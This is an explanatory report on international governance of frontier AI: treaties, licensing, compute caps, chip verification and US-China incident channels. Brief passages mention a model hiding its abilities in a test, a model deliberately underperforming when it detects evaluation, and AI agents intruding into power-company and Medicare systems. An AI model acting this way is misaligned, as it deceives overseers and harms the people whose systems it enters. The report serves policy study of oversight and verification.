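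Members would trade AI technology only with countries that met the standards. Trager notes that the Netherlands could withhold its lithography machines, South Korea its memory chips, and Japan and Taiwan their chipmaking materials. He thinks the United States and China would probably join, especially if their trading partners did.

That threat would work best against middle-sized countries. The Dutch government already refuses to let China have the most advanced lithography machines, so withholding them would add no pressure. Offering to resume sales might persuade China to join, but Washington would object. Denying the machines to American chipmakers would invite retaliation from a country the Netherlands relies on for defence. Past controls have also encouraged China to make its own supplies. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*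 notes that within a year of tighter American controls, China's SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips that the controls were meant to block.

### An agency that licenses training runs

In May 2023, three OpenAI leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, proposed a stronger international authority that would deal directly with developers whose projects exceeded a certain level of capability or computing power. It would require audits, inspect systems and limit how companies released them.

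*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a more detailed version, a treaty requiring close oversight of developers above a compute threshold. A network of the government institutes that already test models would oversee audits of the model and of the developer's security and management, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* argues that such a treaty should restrict AI only when models come close to posing a global threat, and that China, which is outside the present network, must join.

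To train a successor under this system, Juniper's maker would submit its plans before starting, let evaluators test the partly trained model at agreed points, and stop training if they found a dangerous ability. The final model would need approval before release. American officials could object to a pause but not lift it themselves.

An international body can work this way if governments give it legal power. Since 2014 the European Central Bank has directly supervised the largest banks in the euro area, and it can withdraw their licences. But those countries already share a currency, a body of law and a court.

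The International Seabed Authority is a more realistic guide to how an international AI agency would fare among rival countries. It decides which companies may explore for minerals on the ocean floor beyond national waters. By April 2025, it had spent about a decade writing rules for commercial mining without finishing them. That month President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining in the same area, although the United States had never joined the Authority, and a company applied for a permit within days. A frontier AI developer could likewise seek permission from its home government if that government rejected the AI agency's authority.

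The agency would also need to know which models are safe, and scientists cannot yet determine this reliably. If the agency tested for the wrong things, its licence could do harm by reassuring people about an unsafe model. This is one reason some researchers would forbid large training runs altogether.

### A treaty that stops frontier training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt progress, possibly for decades, towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which believes that superintelligence would probably kill everyone if companies built it with current methods.

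| Training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Approval, monitoring and only listed techniques |
| More than 10^24 operations | Forbidden |
| More than 10^23 further operations on an existing model | Forbidden |

These limits are very low. GPT-4 took about 21 times the computation the cap allows, and Kimi K2 Thinking took about four times. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text from If Anyone Builds It, describes many of its numbers as guesses that need more study.

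To stop secret training, the draft also limits who may hold chips. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s would take this long to reach the cap:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

They could pass the lower threshold in 18 days, so the chip limit does not prevent small violations, but it makes large ones impractically slow.

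The cap would weaken quickly if researchers kept finding better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, after three years a training run at the cap would achieve what would have taken 27 times as much computation at the start, more than GPT-4 needed. So the draft also bans research that advances general AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the ban would affect thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills. The research ban may be the hardest part of the draft to put into American law because of the First Amendment.

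An executive council would run the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members, and it could later admit other powerful states. The council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of a technical body beneath it.

Countries outside the treaty would first lose access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could use diplomacy and economic sanctions, and then other means of disrupting the project. Any unauthorised development beyond the limits would count as an attempt at superintelligence, so a government could not avoid these measures by calling its project an ordinary chatbot.

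The draft controls training much more than use. It acknowledges that if a company has already trained a model capable of causing a catastrophe, governments would also need to control how people run it, which would be more intrusive. The break-ins of 2026 make that problem more pressing than when the draft was written.

Other groups want to slow development rather than halt it indefinitely. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

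### One laboratory for the most dangerous work

A joint laboratory would let rival governments develop the most powerful models together. An article in Lawfare argues that racing to build advanced AI is too dangerous, but that giving it up would mean losing too much in medicines, inventions and wealth. A model is computer code, so the United States could give China a copy and still have its own.

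This argument is convincing for medical research but not for military power. A military lead is valuable in large part because the other side lacks the same ability. If both countries received a model that found flaws in weapons systems, neither would gain an advantage, and a government that expects to win the race would see that as a loss.

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium, a laboratory with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Member governments would fund this single, highly secure institution, forbid all other advanced AI development on their territory, and share the benefits. Companies could still build narrow systems, such as a model that reads X-rays. The proposal does not settle how governments would enforce the ban, so the consortium would need something like the cap treaty's limits to keep its monopoly.

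Rival powers have worked together on a laboratory before. The United States, China, Russia and the EU are among the members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. The idea grew out of talks between Reagan and Gorbachev in 1985, the members signed their agreement in 2006, and in 2024 the managers postponed the start of research to 2034. No country had to close its own fusion programme to join, whereas the proposed AI laboratory would require OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to give up their most valuable work, and they would resist.

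A joint project could also follow a halt. Scher and colleagues list a cautious, globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions they propose. One advantage of this order is that governments would already have located the chips and would know whether they could trust each other's reports.

### OpenAI's call for American standards

In September 2026 OpenAI called for international standards led by the United States, without a licensing system. This differs greatly from the inspection authority its leaders proposed in 2023. The company is at least as worried about the technology as it was then. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a plan for federal rules published in June, describes early signs that AI is speeding up its own development.

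American leadership would be quick to set up, because most leading developers are American and already work with the government's testers. Other governments could adopt the American standards without developing their own. But they would depend on an administration that cut off its allies' access to two models in June, and Chinese developers would have no reason to follow its rules. Without licences, a developer whose model failed a test could still release it unless another law prohibited the release.

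### A training run in a country that has not joined

Suppose Malaysia has stayed out of whichever scheme other countries have adopted. A company in Johor starts training a model on 20,000 advanced chips that it already owns. At the chip speeds used in the earlier explanation of compute thresholds, the company performs about 7 × 10^23 operations a day. The run passes 10^24 operations on the second day and 10^25 after about two weeks, and ends after 90 days.

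Under certification, the international body would not deal with the company. It would list Malaysia as uncertified, and members would stop selling chips to Malaysia and buying AI services from it. Neither measure would interrupt a training run on chips the company already has. The Malaysian government might order the company to stop to protect the country's large electronics exports, but Thailand's experience suggests that this could take much longer than 90 days.

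A licensing agency could not require the company to apply for a licence. Its members could keep the finished model out of their markets and use their own laws against the company's suppliers. For instance, if an American company operated the data centre, the US government could try to order it to switch the machines off, and in that case the agency would mainly provide a warning.

The cap treaty would allow the strongest response. The company's chips amount to 1,250 times the largest cluster the draft allows outside monitored facilities, so members should have found them or blocked their sale long before the run began. If they had not, they would have a day or two before the run crossed the cap. Economic sanctions rarely work in 90 days, so members might consider sabotage or an attack.

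A treaty between other countries cannot give them legal rights over Malaysia. Bombing the data centre would violate the UN Charter unless the Security Council had authorised it or the attackers were defending themselves against an armed attack. The Council condemned Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which Israel had justified as preventing a future danger. Sabotaging the computers remotely would still mean exercising power on Malaysian territory without consent. Scher and colleagues consider creating a single superintelligence comparable in danger to a mass nuclear exchange. Someone who agrees may think an illegal strike is justified, but experts dispute that estimate of the risk, and the attackers could be wrong about what the company was building.

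A joint laboratory could offer Malaysia membership and a share of the benefits in exchange for stopping the run. That might be cheaper and faster than sanctions, but it would also show other governments that they can get an offer by starting a dangerous project.

Few outsiders have enough chips to create this problem. According to figures in the Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity is outside the United States, China and the EU. If those three agreed on a scheme, they could probably deal with a company in Johor, Malaysia, by controlling its chip supply. If the United States or China stayed out, the others would have far less power over that country than over Malaysia.

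### Would the United States and China agree?

In *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI*, Lee, a former president of the South Korean university KAIST, describes the U.S.-China AI rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma. Lee argues that both governments would benefit from safeguards, but that neither wants to slow down first because the other might speed ahead.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. The disagreement can turn on how much a government expects to gain by racing while its rival holds back. Suppose the American government values the possible outcomes like this:

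| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **United States races** | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that China holds back. Restraint is then worth 3*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Restraint is better if

3*p* > *p* + 1, so *p* > ½

With these values, the United States should hold back if it thinks China is more likely than not to do the same. If winning alone is worth 4 instead of 2, racing is worth 3*p* + 1, which is always more than the 3*p* from restraint, so restraint isn't worthwhile however likely China is to hold back. A government that fears losing control of its own models will give winning alone the lower value, while one that expects its models to obey and bring lasting dominance will give it the higher value.

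Trust matters only in the first situation, where governments can build it by checking each other. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Each successful check would raise *p*.

The terms also have to be acceptable to the country that is behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten trade limits to get a mutual deal. The threat might persuade China to negotiate, but it could also confirm Chinese suspicions that safety is a pretext for staying ahead. Lee sees a better reason for China to take part, since its leaders care about social stability and would not want AI to hack state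 institutions.

For now the American government is the bigger obstacle. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, says President Trump strongly opposes any binding AI regulation. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, and Wiblin expects the Democrats to have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. A treaty would be harder, since the president would have to negotiate it before the Senate could approve it.

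If the great powers refuse to take part, other countries could start without them. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil, together with the EU, to make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-release testing and independent audits. A developer could ignore one of these markets but would find it expensive to ignore them all. This is the most plausible response to a great-power refusal because these countries could act without anyone's permission. It would still have little effect on models that developers never sell.

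Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. If so, it would help to have a draft that officials have already debated, because frightened governments tend to adopt whatever is ready.

### Capture, delay and concentrated power

A regulator is *captured* when it serves the industry it is supposed to control. *Local detours on a narrow path* describes a scenario in which regulatory capture in China undermines a treaty. Under pressure from laboratories and local officials, regulators first accept an underreported training run and then a test in which a model has hidden its abilities. Eventually a laboratory approaches superintelligence, and the regulator is either unaware of it or helping.

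American companies have a different kind of influence. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* reports that the heads of three leading developers published their own plans for regulation in June and July 2026. Amodei proposed compulsory outside testing and a legal power to block releases, and Hassabis proposed a standards body funded by the industry. Companies know the technology best, and Amodei's plan would constrain his own company. But as Lee points out, rules that only rich developers can afford to follow would also protect them from competitors.

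Certification is more exposed to regulatory capture than direct licensing because it relies on national regulators to judge companies. But an international licensing agency would hire from the same small group of experts, and a company that captured it would have captured the regulator for every country. Under certification, other countries could still refuse a model that its home regulator had approved, as China did with the Boeing aircraft. Trager and colleagues also propose giving independent experts and countries without frontier developers seats on the governing board.

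Delay is a fairer objection to treaties than to standards. The FATF adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks. Its members already had an organisation and broadly agreed on the danger, which is a good argument for creating an AI body before governments agree on everything it should do. Scher and colleagues also suggest reaching their full treaty in stages, beginning with measures to build confidence and openness, though governments might stop after the easy stages.

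The objection about power is strongest against the joint laboratory. Whoever controlled the only advanced models could use them against political opponents or other countries, and nobody else would have a comparable model to resist with. Dividing the weights or the passwords among several governments would help, but only while those governments remained rivals.

The cap treaty would give two governments control over everyone else's access to chips, and would require close monitoring of data centres and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people at a private company in control of superintelligence. That is a good answer for anyone who thinks superintelligence is near, but someone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting surveillance long before the danger it is meant to prevent. An expiry date would make the powers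 easier to end, since members would have to vote to renew them, but developers would then know how long to wait.

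## Could foreign inspectors check compliance without taking secrets?

Foreign inspectors could probably check whether a large data centre complies with an agreed limit without copying the models inside it. They would find it much harder to detect small training runs, copied weights or new algorithms. Most of the equipment that would protect a developer's secrets is still at the design or prototype stage, and neither the US nor the Chinese government has agreed to admit the other's inspectors.

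Both governments have reason to suspect inspectors of spying. In 1999 it emerged that American intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. A frontier laboratory would be an even better target, because a spy who copied a model's weights would have the finished model.

### How nuclear inspections work

Foreign inspectors need the host state's consent. Governments usually give it in a treaty, long before any particular visit, and write limits into it.

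The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the best-known system. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept the agency's inspections. The basic system has three steps:

1. **Declaration.** The state lists its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it.
2. **Accounting.** Each facility records what arrives, what leaves and what remains.
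3. **Routine inspection.** Inspectors compare the records with the material, take samples, and install seals and cameras that work between visits.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of enriched uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should then hold

500 + 200 − 180 = 520 kg

If an operator's records show 520 kg of nuclear material and inspectors find 515 kg, the operator has to explain the missing 5 kg, which may be only a measurement error. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb.

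Iraq passed these inspections in the 1980s while running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly to check declared material. They did not search the other buildings. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that more than 140 countries have since brought into force. It requires states to declare related research and the manufacture of key equipment. Inspectors can also visit other places, often on 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium. The host may arrange these visits in ways that protect commercial secrets.

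The two countries that matter most for frontier AI have accepted much less. The treaty does not require nuclear-armed states to admit inspectors, so the United States and China each chose which civilian facilities to offer. *Local detours on a narrow path* notes that the IAEA inspects in China alongside two Chinese agencies, and describes this as a possible precedent for AI. The precedent is useful, but it covers only the facilities China volunteered. The American version of the Additional Protocol likewise lets the United States exclude activities of direct national security significance.

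A state can also withdraw its consent. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993 and expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002. Even so, other governments learned from the refusal that something was wrong.

### The inspection nobody requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further on paper. Any member can demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member state, and the host has no right to refuse. The governing council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. But the host may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a certain number of rooms, which they pick at random.

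No state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 28 years. A state that requests one may have to reveal how it learned of a violation, and it loses credibility if its accusation is wrong. It also invites the accused state to demand an inspection in return. The threat of inspection may have deterred some cheating, but nobody can measure that.

American law also weakens this right. It lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds, although the treaty contains no such exception, and it bars inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. Congress would probably want similar protection for model weights, and the Fourth Amendment would also limit searches of American companies. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from the VCDNP, a disarmament centre in Vienna, says a verification system must be acceptable to all parties as well as feasible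 and effective. Inspectors may achieve more with a limited right they use every month than with a broad one that governments are afraid to invoke.

### Where the comparison with uranium fails

| | Enriched uranium | AI chips | Model weights | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, by weight | Yes, by serial number | Only the copies they know about | No |
| Who can make it? | A few states with large plants | A handful of companies | Anyone with enough chips | A skilled researcher |
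| Does theft leave a gap? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Does it show its purpose? | Partly, because very high enrichment has few civilian uses | No | Only after testing | Rarely |

Chips are the closest match, because they are countable and hard to hide in large numbers. But a chip used to train a dangerous model looks the same as one used to forecast the weather, and its owner can switch between the two in minutes. So inspectors need to know what chips are used for as well as where they are.

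Nuclear accounting doesn't work for model weights because it detects theft by checking for missing material, such as 5 kg of uranium, and copying Juniper's weights leaves the original untouched.

Algorithms are even harder to check, because a researcher can memorize one and carry it across a border. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) looks for ways to check limits on research, such as those the draft cap treaty would impose. It also acknowledges that research on verification could help evaders, and that others could misuse the methods. Inspectors cannot examine ideas, but they might limit the experiments that researchers run on large numbers of chips.

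### How many chips does a large run need?

Take the same chip as in the earlier examples, which performs 10^15 operations a second at its peak and achieves 40% of that in practice. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so a training run of 10^26 operations needs

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000 chips

At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, they would draw some 45 megawatts, about as much as 37,000 American homes use on average. That is hard to hide, but the number of chips depends heavily on the assumptions:

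| Change to the estimate | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| None | 32,000 |
| Chips achieve 30% of peak speed | 43,000 |
| Chips are 2.5 times as fast | 13,000 |
| The run lasts a year | 8,000 |
| The run takes 10^25 operations | 3,200 |
| The run takes 4 × 10^24 operations, like Kimi K2 Thinking | 1,300 |

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that outsiders can detect a facility with computing power equal to about 10,000 H100s. That figure comes from a single analysis, which did not establish the smallest detectable facility, and researchers have barely studied deliberate concealment. A developer willing to take longer could complete a training run of 10^26 operations with fewer than 10,000 H100s. Enforcing a rule aimed at models like Kimi K2 Thinking would require much more sensitive detection methods.

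### Registering and locating chips

According to the *Summary* (2026) by MIRI, the institute behind the draft cap treaty, governments checking a halt or limit would want to know where the chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do. A *chip registry* records where the chips are. Manufacturers report each chip's serial number and buyer, owners report any resale, and inspectors visit data centres to count the chips.

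A location check makes the registry harder to cheat. A server sends a chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most this far away:

200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

A cheater can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster, so a server in Singapore could confirm that a chip is not in Beijing. It might not distinguish Singapore from Johor, across the strait. The check fails if someone extracts the chip's key and answers from another place. It reveals a chip's rough location and nothing about the model running on it.

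*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists location checks among the methods that could be working in about a year. It also covers checks on who uses the chips and for what, which the Commerce Department, exporters or accredited auditors could carry out. These methods are mainly meant to enforce American export controls, where the seller can set conditions. A treaty with China would also have to cover Huawei's chips, which no American exporter sells.

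The first declaration would be awkward for both sides, because an honest Chinese list would include smuggled American-designed chips and so reveal breaches of American law. The United States might have to promise not to punish the people involved. Otherwise, China would have a reason to leave out the chips that inspectors would most want to find.

### Monitoring power and networks

A meter on a data centre's power supply shows roughly how hard its chips are working. This can help inspectors tell training from chatbot use, because training often makes thousands of chips speed up and slow down together, while chatbot use rises and falls with the time of day. Power meters are ordinary equipment and reveal little about a model. But their readings are easy to misinterpret, because an operator could run other work that hides the pattern, whether deliberately or by accident.

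Network monitoring is more informative because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results to train a large model. Much smaller groups of chips can answer customers' questions, so heavy traffic between groups could be a sign of training. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes devices that tap network connections, along with power monitors and ways to erase memory securely. Inspectors would use them to check narrow claims while the weights and data stay hidden.

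Inspectors can keep a *fingerprint* of the traffic instead of a copy, which would reveal the secrets in it. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the data that changes if the data are altered. The host keeps the data, and inspectors can later use the fingerprint to confirm that the host has not changed them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves a group of chips. The design does not require both governments to trust the same processor, which each might suspect the other of tampering with.

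These records are only raw evidence, and inspectors still have to work out what the chips did with the data. A tap records only the traffic on the cable it is attached to, so someone would have to inspect the wiring on the first day and after every repair.

### Rerunning part of the training

Training software regularly saves copies of the weights. A developer could give inspectors a fingerprint of each copy and of the data used between copies. Later, the inspectors would choose a few pairs of consecutive copies at random, repeat the training from the first copy in each pair, and check whether the result matched the second.

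They would not need to repeat much. Say Juniper's maker divides its run into 10,000 intervals and lies about 5% of them. If inspectors check 60 intervals, their chance of missing every lie is

0.95^60 ≈ 0.046

Inspectors would catch the company about 95% of the time after repeating 0.6% of the training run. The check could show, for example, that the company stayed under the computation limit and did not use forbidden data.

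This method has two weaknesses. Chips can round numbers slightly differently each time, so an honest rerun may not match exactly, and inspectors must accept a margin of error that a cheater might exploit. Accurate records of one run also do not rule out a second run on undeclared chips, so the method depends on a good chip count. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reports no known prototype that meets the standard needed for a related check on models already in use.

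An inspector who repeats the training needs the weights and data, which the developer will not want to give to foreigners. Lawfare describes a cryptographic alternative in which the developer runs agreed code on its private data and gives the inspector the result, with proof that it used the right code and data. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, supports the same idea in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, and also wants tamper-evident records of what a model did after release. The mathematics is sound, but producing such a proof usually takes far more computing than the original work, so for now the method is better suited to checking small claims than a whole training run.

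### Testing a model in a sealed room

None of the methods so far shows what a model can do. To find out, inspectors need to question the model. The developer wants to keep the weights secret, and the inspectors want to keep their questions secret so that nobody can train the model to pass.

To test Juniper, its maker could load a copy onto a computer in a room that both sides have searched and that has no outside connection. The inspectors would bring their questions and leave with only the agreed scores. Staff would then destroy the computer's storage while both sides watched.

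Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a similar problem, developing equipment to check plutonium from weapons without revealing a warhead's design. A detector took detailed measurements of a container's contents, but its display showed only whether the container had passed. The partners built prototypes but never put them into regular use.

Governments already test frontier models with developers' help, but no facility is known to have both American and Chinese approval. A cheater could also submit a weaker model than the one it uses. Fingerprints would help catch this substitution if inspectors could compare the tested weights with those in the data centre, but they would not help if the model detected the test and deliberately underperformed.

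### Employees who report violations

An employee may know about a secret data centre that no meter covers. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear plant, gave a British newspaper photographs of the plant. Israel abducted him and jailed him for 18 years.

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by United Nations scientific advisers, warns that companies' own reports cannot replace outside oversight and recommends protecting employees so they can confirm or contradict their employers' claims. California already protects some of these employees, but a Chinese engineer who reported a secret project to foreign inspectors would risk prosecution.

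Relying on whistleblowers is the method most likely to expose secrets, since an employee can hand over far more than evidence of a violation. A treaty could reduce that risk by directing reports to a small office that passes on only what inspectors need. Governments could still avoid detection by telling very few people about a secret project, which will get easier as AI takes over more of a laboratory's work and such projects need fewer employees.

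### How soon could these methods work?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, ranging from features built into chips to whistleblower programmes. Many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced a determined attacker. Layers help because two methods that each miss 30% of violations together miss only 9%, provided that the same trick does not defeat both.

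The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic, despite pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. It finds that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements, while others need major investment. It estimates that rules on data centres could become verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort. That estimate is believable for large, declared data centres, but it applies less to secret ones.

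Governments that want to start verification quickly could use more human inspectors. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. But inspectors walking around a data centre would see more than a meter records, so starting sooner this way would expose more of the host's secrets. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) suggests building an incomplete system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps once governments want to.

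On 24 November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers published a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It concludes that verification could widen the range of risks on which the United States and China can cooperate. Broad goals such as "develop AI safely" first have to be turned into concrete claims that someone can check, such as "this data centre did not train a model above 10^26 operations". The paper describes three complementary approaches, which rely on oversight, proof and infrastructure.

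Shih and colleagues also want the countries to develop the tools in a way that both can trust. Neither government would install a monitoring device that the other had designed alone. But they found that some methods are more mature than others, and they think acceptable arrangements will need more research, testing and talks with officials and industry. The paper shows that experts from both countries can agree on a research agenda, but it doesn't commit either government to anything.

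### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

At their summit in Washington in late September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, a much simpler start than inspections. The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence".

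The arrangement has no means of enforcement or verification, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out. The article compares it to the voluntary confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which aimed to keep accidents from being mistaken for attacks. Such measures could be valuable if, for example, an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's computers, because Beijing would want to know quickly whether the US government had sent it.

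The US and Chinese governments have left open most details of their planned AI incident channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (17 November 2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested a clearer trigger, which was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country.

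A government can pass on only what it knows, and Lee and Hedlin argue that American and Chinese companies do not yet give their governments the information that the channel would need. During OpenAI's delay in reporting the Medicare intrusion, American officials could not have shared news of it over a hotline unless the company had told them first.

Presidents Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* in The Straits Times reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

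The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans must take part in any major military decision involving AI. No written statement from the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Chip counts and network taps would help little, because they cannot show whether an officer considered a machine's advice or approved it without thinking.

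The think tank IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid advances in AI and to prepare ways of verifying them. The idea has some support in the industry. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the US government to prepare for an internationally coordinated slowdown in automated AI research. Technical preparation could go ahead without an arms-control treaty for AI, which Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

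The nuclear treaties offer a good model for the channel itself. The Soviet Union did not publicly acknowledge the April 1986 Chernobyl accident until two days later, after a Swedish power plant had detected the radiation. By September, governments had adopted a convention that requires a state to report such an accident and disclose specified details, including its time, place and likely cause. The United States and China are both parties to it. An AI version would need stricter rules on timing, because an intruding agent may leave no comparable sign for other countries to detect.

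## How much national autonomy should give way to shared rules?

Even if inspectors could check compliance with a rule perfectly, governments would still have to agree on who should write it. A government loses some autonomy whenever it accepts a rule that it cannot change alone, even if its own officials enforce it. That loss is worth accepting to prevent a few dangers that one country can create for all the others. For most other questions about AI, the case for shared rules is weak.

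### When a safeguard does not pay for one country

Take a safeguard, such as tighter security for model weights, that costs a state 10 and prevents expected harm of 50 across the world. Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, and the units could be billions of dollars. If 15% of that harm would fall on the state itself, it gains

0.15 × 50 = 7.5

The state would pay 10 to avoid 7.5 in harm to itself, so it declines, even though the world would be better off by 40. Paying makes sense for the state only if it bears at least 20% of the harm.

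Suppose six states face the same choice, and each bears 15% of the harm that any of them could cause. If all six adopt the safeguard, each saves 6 × 7.5 = 45 and pays 10, for a net gain of 35. A state that dropped out while the other five carried on would save 37.5 and pay nothing, so each state would prefer to be exempt while the others are bound. But leaving gains a state only 2.5, so a modest penalty for leaving or payment for staying would remove that incentive.

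Omar Al Olama, the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), made this argument without calculations. Warner (2023), in *UAE calls for global coalition to police artificial intelligence*, quotes him as saying that even with the best safeguards at home, AI that went wrong in another country "is going to harm our people".

The example fits countries with frontier laboratories less well. The United States has about 4% of the world's people but about a quarter of its economic output. If the danger is a pandemic that kills the same proportion of people in every country, the American share of the 50 is about 2, and the government should decline to pay. If the danger is a financial collapse that destroys the same proportion of wealth in every country, the share is about 12.5, and the government should pay even without a treaty.

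Self-interest was enough to justify US action to protect the ozone layer. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that limiting ozone-destroying chemicals would cost the country about $21 billion and bring Americans more than $1.3 trillion in benefits, even if no other country followed. A government that believed frontier AI could kill most of its citizens would have a similar reason to act alone. President Trump does not believe this. In September 2026 he said that people who warn about AI are "bringing up things that won't happen", according to Republic World's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*. Sharing the costs more fairly would not settle a disagreement about whether the danger exists.

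### Do countries race to lower their standards?

If strict rules drive developers away, each government has a reason to be slightly more lenient than its neighbours, and all of them may end up with weaker rules than any of them wanted. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned against such a race at the Bridgetown summit.

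Company taxes are the clearest precedent. The economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman calculate that the average rate worldwide fell from 49% in 1985 to 24% in 2018. In a 2013 study of 135 countries, Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati found a similar pattern in labour standards. Governments tended to weaken their protection of workers when others did, more through weaker enforcement than through changes to the law. But standards can also rise. When California tightened its limits on car exhaust, manufacturers met them to keep their Californian customers, and other states copied the rules.

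The evidence on AI is mixed too. Trump's reason for going slowly on regulation is that "whoever wins AI wins", and House Speaker Mike Johnson also worries about losing the American lead over China. South Korea has deferred most investigations under its new act, and the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, although its technical standards were also late. Neither repealed its law, which resembles the pattern in the labour study. But New York and Illinois followed California instead of undercutting it.

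Rules tied to sales should be harder to avoid by moving than rules tied to location. A developer that moves from Paris to Dubai is no longer subject to French building inspections, but it must still comply with the AI Act to sell to customers in the EU.

### The case for deciding at home

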